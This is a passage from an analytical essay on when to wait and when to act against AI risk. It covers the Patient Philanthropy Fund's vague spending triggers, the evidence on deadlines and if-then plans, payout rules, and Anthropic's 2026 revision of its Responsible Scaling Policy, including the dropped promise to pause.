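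One test is whether a fund is learning and building while it waits. The PPF makes small grants partly for practice. One of them led the staff to conclude that databases of funding and public forecasts could help a patient donor see when a field is losing money, according to Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security*. The fund also planned to add one or two members to its committee in its early years, and the committee has grown from four to five. Granting $5,393 is limited practice for spending $3 million, but the staff get better practice from the GCR Fund, which granted $1.67 million to ten organisations in 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025).

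*A condition for spending.* The fund's weakest point is its vague description of when it will spend. It says on its page that it will step in when "an extraordinary time, need, or opportunity arises", but gives no figure or date. Other statements are a little more definite. Philip Trammell, who sits on the committee, expects the fund to do the most good after "a really sharp spike in need or a fall in funding". Founders Pledge's *How the Patient Philanthropy and Global Catastrophic Risks Funds work together* mentions a pandemic that might threaten humanity's existence. A donor still couldn't tell from these statements whether the condition had been met in a given year.

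Founders Pledge has set a more exact condition for making its Patient Philanthropy Fund independent. *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, the 2021 launch post, says that the fund will become an independent charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million. In a comment on the post, the fund's team explained that they wanted "to be really clear about committing" to this. But the condition only covers who runs the money, not when to spend it.

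The nearest thing to a trigger is a major funder leaving an important field, which Founders Pledge names as one potential use of the fund. This has already happened once, when the MacArthur Foundation left nuclear security. Founders Pledge first estimated the shortfall at over $7 million. The fund paid $2,000 for an analysis by Alex Toma, who runs a network of peace and security funders. Toma estimated a shortfall of about $5 million a year after 2023, unless another large funder arrived, and thought the next few years might be a brief chance to reshape the field.

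The fund still held back, for defensible reasons. It had only about $2 million at the time, so it could not have filled the gap for even one year. Toma also thought that some of the organisations had been on "philanthropic life support" and that closing a few might be healthy. But donors would want to know what would be enough to make the fund spend, if a loss of $5 million a year in one of the most important fields was not. By 2024, Founders Pledge reported that no need or opportunity since the launch had warranted a large grant.

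The fund has never set a date for a large grant, so it has never missed one. It has made its small grant every year, as promised. In late 2024 it hoped to reach $10 million "within the next couple of years", and it now has about a third of that. Because this was a hope about fundraising, failing to meet it is no evidence of whether the committee would spend.

Founders Pledge has a patient fund and another fund that is already spending. The reversal test is whether, if patience is right for the first, Founders Pledge should close the second and save its money. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that the second fund directed over $1 million to reducing the risks of advanced AI, because they are "no longer hypothetical". It gave $100,000 to help the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, defend the country's AI safety institutions during a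 "narrow window". The patient fund gave the same think tank $2,600 in 2024.

Its answer is that donors can reasonably split their money, because nobody knows whether the most dangerous time is now or later. In one of its examples, Alex, a donor who is hopeful about current AI safety research, puts 20 per cent into the patient fund. Bo, who expects powerful AI to look quite different from today's systems, puts in 80 per cent. This argument does survive reversal, because a donor who had given everything to urgent work could move some of it to savings on the same grounds. It justifies having a patient fund, but it doesn't help decide when that fund should spend.

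The rule for spending is harder to reverse. The original plan, *Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge*, would allow grants only when there was "a strong case" that a donation beat continued investment. The reversed rule would allow continued investment only when there was a strong case that it beat giving. When the evidence is weak in both directions, the original rule keeps all the money invested and the reversed rule spends it. Defending the original rule therefore requires a reason why doubt should favour saving. The best reason is that the committee can still give next year if it waits but can't recover a grant. That reason gets weaker as the hazard rate rises.

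The fund could still defend its inactivity in 2026. The need for work on AI has risen sharply, but so has the money for it, and the fund was designed mainly for needs that other donors don't cover. A donor who expects powerful AI in the late 2030s could reasonably support the fund on that basis. But a donor who expects it by 2028 has little reason to, unless the committee says what it would spend the money on before then.

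### The student who trains for five years

Suppose a student who wants to reduce the risk from AI is choosing between a junior research job today and five years of study. In the job, she would do 1 unit of good a year at first and 2 units a year after five years of learning at work. If she studied, she would do none for five years and then 3 units a year.

Let S be the chance that the danger hasn't arrived after five years. With a constant hazard rate, a share 1 − S of the years she can expect before the danger arrives will fall within the first five, and a share S will fall after that. Leaving retirement aside, the good she can expect to do is in proportion to

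- (1 − S) + 2S = 1 + S if she takes the job,
- 3S if she studies.

She should study if 3S is more than 1 + S, which is when S is above 50 per cent.

| Even odds of powerful AI by | Chance that she finishes in time (S) | Good done by studying, compared with taking the job |
|---|---|---|
| 2038 | 75% | 1.28 times |
| 2033 | 61% | 1.14 times |
| 2028 | 18% | 0.45 times |

Studying is clearly better if there are even odds of powerful AI by 2038, but it does less than half as much good as the job if there are even odds by 2028. The result in the middle row is sensitive to how much she gains from study. If five years of it would bring her to only 2.5 units a year, S would have to be above 67 per cent for studying to be better. She should then take the job unless she expects powerful AI later than about 2035.

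These figures hold only if somebody will hire her. Coefficient Giving puts the admission rate for the MATS training programme at 4 to 7 per cent. If no employer or programme will take her yet, and the alternative is an unrelated job, she gives up very little direct work by studying, whatever date she expects. She should then look for the shortest training that would get her hired, because a one-year course is far more likely to finish in time than a five-year one.

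She can name what she expects to gain by listing the skills employers want that she lacks, and she will presumably spend the five years learning them. "When I get into MATS" is an observable end to the wait, but at those admission rates an average applicant who tries four times has a 15 to 25 per cent chance of getting in at least once. She also needs a date by which she will look for other work on AI risk. At 22, she probably has no record of keeping such dates, so her friends will learn little from her past until she reaches one.

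She can reverse the choice by imagining that she already has the junior job and asking whether she would resign to study for five years. By the table's figures for 2038, she should resign, unless leaving would make it hard to get back in. If she would never consider resigning, she may be at university because she is already there, or because she likes it. Her answer doesn't change the figures, so a student who expects powerful AI in 2038 may be right to stay even if she stays because she loves university and hardly thinks about the reason that justifies it. If she expects it by 2028, she should probably take the job, however good her motives for studying.

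## Which safeguards keep a decision to wait from drifting?

A student who decides to train for five years may have grown fond of university by the fifth, when she has to stop. A donor who saves for ten years may likewise be reluctant to give when the time comes. In the earlier example, the donor had only a 60 per cent chance of giving after the wait, so her plan did 0.88 times as much expected good as giving at once. If a safeguard raised that chance to 80 per cent, the plan would do 0.8 × 1.46 ≈ 1.17 times as much, and she would be right to wait. But a safeguard can also make her give when she should keep waiting.

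### Deadlines

A deadline gives people a reason to act now that they would otherwise not have until much later. In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) tested whether people would set deadlines for themselves and whether the deadlines helped. In one study, 99 professionals on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had to write three short papers. One class got evenly spaced deadlines. Students in the other class chose their own and lost 1 per cent of a paper's grade for each day it was late. They had good reason to choose the last day of the course for all three papers, because they could still submit early and would get no feedback before the end, but only 27 per cent did. The class with fixed deadlines averaged higher grades (88.8 against 85.7), but some other difference between the classes could explain that.

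Ariely and Wertenbroch paid 60 students to find mistakes in three long, meaningless texts over three weeks. Students with weekly deadlines found the most mistakes, those who set their own deadlines found fewer, and those with a single deadline at the end found the fewest.

*Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026) repeated the proofreading study with 120 people and did not reproduce that result. The deadlines made almost no difference to how many mistakes people found, how late they submitted their work or how much they earned. According to the replication's 2024 preprint, 51 of the 120 never submitted even the first text, whereas everyone in the original study finished all three. The preprint also reports odd patterns in the original data, including that students who found many mistakes in one text were hardly more likely to find many in the next. In the replication,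 the numbers of mistakes people found in each text were very strongly correlated.

Bisin and Hyndman (2014), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, also found that many students chose binding deadlines but completed no more tasks because of them. This is not fully independent support, because the two studies probably share authors (the preprint describes Bisin and Hyndman's reasoning as "we argued"). Bisin and Hyndman suggest that students put the work off until just before the deadline, then ran out of time because they had misjudged how hard it was.

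Deadlines may also work differently when someone else benefits. For *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion* (2021), Knowles, Servátka and colleagues wrote to 3,276 New Zealanders and offered to give $10 to charity for each person who filled in a five-minute survey. They compare their results with an earlier experiment in which Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir offered students $5 each to return a long questionnaire.

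| Deadline | Replied for charity | Replied for $5 of their own |
|---|---|---|
| Short (one week for the charity, five days for the $5) | 6.6% | 60% |
| Longer (one month, three weeks) | 5.5% | 42% |
| None | 8.3% | 25% |

In both experiments, the one-month deadline drew fewer replies than the shorter one. Knowles and colleagues think that people given a month felt free to put the survey off, and that some then forgot it. But having no deadline drew the most replies in the charity experiment and the fewest in the money experiment, and they can only guess why. The charity figures come from only 59 to 89 replies in each group.

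A donor therefore shouldn't rely on a deadline alone to make her give, especially a distant one. She can move a deadline she set herself, and one she can't move may force her to act at a bad moment. For example, if her money must go out by 31 December and a trial reports on 20 January, she has to choose a project without the results. She would have more flexibility if she promised that on 31 December she will either give or tell her co-funders what evidence she is waiting for and when it will arrive, but that promise also leaves more room for excuses.

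### If-then plans

Someone who has set a date may still let it pass because she is busy or never worked out what she would do. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer recommends plans of the form "if this happens, then I will do that", which he calls implementation intentions. Wieber and Gollwitzer give the example of a student who decides that when she turns on her computer, she will first spend twenty minutes on her essay. Turning on the computer then prompts her to start, and she doesn't have to decide again.

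Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer, in *Goal Implementation*, cite an analysis of 94 studies with over 8,000 participants. People with if-then plans did better than people with only a goal, by 0.65 standard deviations. If the results follow a bell curve, the average planner did better than about 74 per cent of people with only a goal. In one study, 64 per cent of women who made an if-then plan to examine their breasts for lumps did so, against 14 per cent of those who made no such plan. Researchers have since pooled 642 tests and found effects ranging from 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the kind of outcome.

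Plans seem to help less with things that people can do on any day. In *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions* (2018), Carrera, Royer and colleagues ran an experiment with 877 gym members. Some chose the days and times when they would exercise over the next two weeks, and the others wrote down when they had exercised in the previous two. The planners went no more often than the rest, although most members believed that planning helps. Prompting people to plan a flu vaccination worked at sites that offered it on one day but not at sites that offered it on several. A donor can give on any working day, so she would do better to tie her plan to an event that happens once, such as a parliamentary hearing.

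A plan can also narrow what someone notices. In one of Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer's experiments, participants listened to a story and tried to spot every five-letter word. People who had made plans for "Laura" and "mouse" caught those two more often but missed more of the other five-letter words. In the same way, the donor who waited for the World Health Organization to declare an emergency missed the better opportunity after a laboratory accident.

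People may also stick to a bad plan. In another experiment, participants looking for the shortest way through a maze planned to press a button whenever they saw a green arrow. The arrow marked a shortcut only 30 per cent of the time, but they were slow to give up the plan unless the experimenter told them they were failing. A donor could therefore ask a colleague to review her plan every year.

### Help from other people and surroundings

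People who seem to have great willpower may have arranged their lives so that they rarely need it. Heath and Anderson defend this idea in *Procrastination and the Extended Will* by comparing self-control to arithmetic. Few people can multiply 43 by 87 in their heads, but most can with pencil and paper. Similarly, a person can rely on her surroundings and on other people for part of her self-control.

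Heath and Anderson call an arrangement that makes the right act easier a *chute*, and one that makes a distraction harder a *ladder*. A runner builds a chute by laying out her clothes the night before. A foundation could build one by checking a laboratory's accounts and drafting the grant agreement before the trial results arrive, so that one signature releases the money. It could build a ladder by requiring a two-thirds vote for any further delay. Other people can help even more. A deadline is stronger if it is also a promise to somebody, and couples sometimes give each other a "license to nag". At the extreme, Ulysses orders his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore any later orders.

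The evidence for this view is suggestive but not strong. Students in their first years at college procrastinate much more than the general public, but their procrastination at college is a poor guide to how they work in other settings. Heath and Anderson infer that the students have lost the parents, routines and study places that used to keep them on track. That would explain both findings, but so would the simpler possibility that they find their coursework dull.

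Safeguards that people set up for themselves are also fragile. When British pubs no longer had to close early, friends could still agree to go home at eleven, but they had to enforce the agreement themselves every night. A foundation's two-thirds rule is weak if a simple majority of the trustees can repeal it. Having outsiders enforce the rule makes it harder to break, but the foundation must then follow it even when the rule is wrong.

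### Rules about money

People can hand over control of their money more easily than control of their time. A donor can use one of several rules to do this, or combine them.

| Rule | What it prevents | How she can still delay | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum yearly payout | A year without giving | She pays the minimum, or pays it to another fund that holds on to it | The chance to save everything for a better year |
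| Irrevocable transfer to a charitable fund | Spending the money on herself | She leaves it in the fund | The money, if she later needs it |
| Fixed closing date | Delay without end | She leaves nearly everything to the last year | Every opportunity after that date |
| A share to spend and a reserve | Using a possible emergency as a reason to save everything | She moves money from the spending share into the reserve | Some good grants, if she chose the wrong split |

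There is little experimental evidence on how well these rules work, but some of their limits can be calculated. American private foundations must pay out 5 per cent a year, while donor-advised funds have no minimum. If a donor-advised fund paid out 5 per cent of its balance at the start of each year and earned nothing on the rest, even odds of powerful AI by 2038 would mean that it spent, on average, about 48 per cent of its money before powerful AI arrived. With even odds by 2028, that falls to about 15 per cent. Raising the payout to 30 per cent would increase the 15 per cent to 59 per cent, though a fund that has to spend so quickly will probably make some poor grants.

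A closing date can also be too late to help. The Gates Foundation plans to close at the end of 2045, which seriously constrains a foundation that works mainly on global health. The same date would hardly constrain a fund concerned with AI. Even if the chance of powerful AI by 2038 is only 50%, the chance that it arrives before the end of 2045 is about two in three.

Splitting the money suits someone who has a real reason to save some of it. A donor with $10 million might promise to give $2 million a year for three years and keep $4 million for emergencies. She can then no longer cite a possible emergency as a reason to refuse an ordinary grant. The Patient Philanthropy Fund's yearly practice grants are a very mild version of this. The split works only if the donor can't easily refill the reserve from the spending share, and if something will eventually cause the reserve to be spent.

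### What makes a good trigger?

A decision to wait needs a trigger for acting that people on both sides of the argument could observe, such as a model passing a particular test. If the trigger is vague, such as "when AI becomes dangerous", someone who would rather not act can nearly always argue that it hasn't occurred.

The trigger also has to leave enough time to act. Suppose an AI company needs three months to test what a model can do and nine months to secure its systems against thieves. If it starts securing them only after tests show that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the protection will be nine months late. The company should choose a weaker ability as the trigger, one that its models are likely to reach at least a year before the dangerous one. This will cause more false alarms, because progress may stall after the weaker ability and the company will have paid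 for protection it didn't need.

The person who is waiting is a poor judge of whether the trigger has occurred, because she may lose something by admitting that it has. A donor could let a colleague decide whether an emergency is serious enough for her to spend her reserve, though the colleague may know less about the field than she does.

People in AI policy have also proposed keeping a "February 2020" checklist, named for the last weeks before COVID-19 shut down much of the world, when the virus was already spreading but most people still lived as usual. Someone could write down, while things are calm, which events would mean a similar moment had arrived for AI and what she would do that week. For instance, she might plan to brief a particular legislator within two days if a leading company reported that AI was doing most of its research. Such a list takes little effort to write, but people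 who saw the same case numbers in February 2020 could disagree about whether it was time to act, so the list should include numerical thresholds for acting.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

An AI company that holds back an expensive safeguard until its models are dangerous enough to need it is also waiting. If-then commitments specify when that wait must end. The company commits to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delaying development or release if it needs more time to prepare them. Holden Karnofsky, who has worked on AI risk as a grantmaker and writer, made the general case for such commitments in 2024.

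Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability.

The policy seems to have done some good. Anthropic (2026) says that having to meet its own standard led it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it introduced in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's. Anthropic is assessing its own policy, but the filters and the other companies' policies do exist.

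On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the promise to pause. It gave several reasons:

- The thresholds were less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.
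- Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research organisation, says that protecting a model from the most capable states is "currently not possible".
- Governments had done less than Anthropic hoped, so it couldn't expect them to make its competitors take the same precautions.

It also feared falling behind less careful companies if it paused alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an unnamed executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member who contrasted the new, more flexible policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens. A company that expects to want to keep training has the same reason to bind itself, but unlike Ulysses, it has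 rivals who could overtake it while it is bound.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund are milder, pointing out that the promise already had an escape clause. It first covered only an extreme emergency, but a later version let Anthropic weaken its protections if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Even so, many people thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

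Williams and Freund worried most that losing the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They add that a pause would have been a credible warning. Governments might respond if a company stopped work because of the danger, but the company would attract much less attention if it called the risk unacceptable in a report and defended carrying on. Still, they prefer an honest change of policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't have kept.

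They are probably right about that, but the change shows that a rule does little to prevent drift if the organisation it binds can rewrite it. Anthropic says it made the change before its models reached the higher levels, when the promise would have restricted it most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July. Those may all have been improvements, since a policy for a fast-changing technology needs updating, but outsiders have to check each one.

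The new policy keeps Anthropic's existing protections. It adds safety goals, which are public but not binding, and a risk report every three to six months. Outsiders review these reports only in certain circumstances, so Williams and Freund say that Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework".

### A threshold met on expectations

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In the February version, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In an amended filing for its share listing on 10 November 2026, the company said it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, and the policy allows either basis.

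Anthropic acted on its expectations instead of waiting for proof that might come too late. This matters especially for faster AI research, which would itself shorten the time left to build safeguards. But outsiders can't observe what a company expects, and another company with the same models could have forecast slower progress and declared nothing. METR, which had seen some of Anthropic's internal data, said the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so an outside judge might have given a warning earlier.

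The declaration also required rather little. Under the February version, when Anthropic reached this threshold, it only had to pursue the relevant goals on its own list. Anthropic recommended that all developers provide a strong argument that catastrophe wouldn't become much more likely, but it didn't commit to providing one itself regardless of what others did.

These mild consequences may have made the threshold easier to declare. Williams and Freund report that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because that could have required very expensive safeguards or a pause. If that is right, a company that judges its own triggers will tend to overlook the demanding ones and declare those that change little. If an outside body with access to internal data made the judgment, this problem would shrink, but the company would have to trust that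 body with valuable secrets.

### When is a strict rule worth its price?

A rule strict enough to stop excuses will sometimes force a person to act too soon. Suppose a donor's deadline has arrived. There is a 20 per cent chance that she has a good reason to wait one more year, after which her money will do 1.5 times as much good. If she has no good reason but is free to decide, there is a 40 per cent chance that she finds an excuse and gives three years late. A strict rule would make her give today in either case.

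Let h be the yearly hazard rate, and leave out investment returns. If giving today is worth 1, her freedom to wait for good reasons adds

0.2 × (1.5(1 − h) − 1),

and her freedom to act on excuses costs

0.8 × 0.4 × (1 − (1 − h)³).

| Even odds of powerful AI by | Gain from good reasons | Loss from excuses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no hazard) | 0.10 | 0 | Freedom to decide |
| 2038 | 0.08 | 0.05 | Freedom to decide |
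| 2033 | 0.07 | 0.08 | Strict rule, narrowly |
| 2028 | 0.01 | 0.21 | Strict rule |

A higher hazard makes waiting on an excuse more harmful and waiting for a good reason less valuable, so it favours the strict rule. With these numbers, the strict rule is better if the hazard is above about 8.5 per cent a year. If the donor had only a 10 per cent chance of acting on an excuse, that threshold would rise to about 20 per cent. She should estimate that chance from what she did at earlier deadlines, because people tend to underestimate how much they will procrastinate.

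The same reasoning applies to an AI company that is putting off a safeguard, but the company would bear most of the burden of acting too soon, while other people would suffer most of the harm from acting too late. If the company makes the calculation itself, it will probably keep more freedom than it should. Governments can correct for this by setting the rule and deciding when to change it. They can also apply the rule to every company, which would address Anthropic's worry about pausing alone. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for such regulation.
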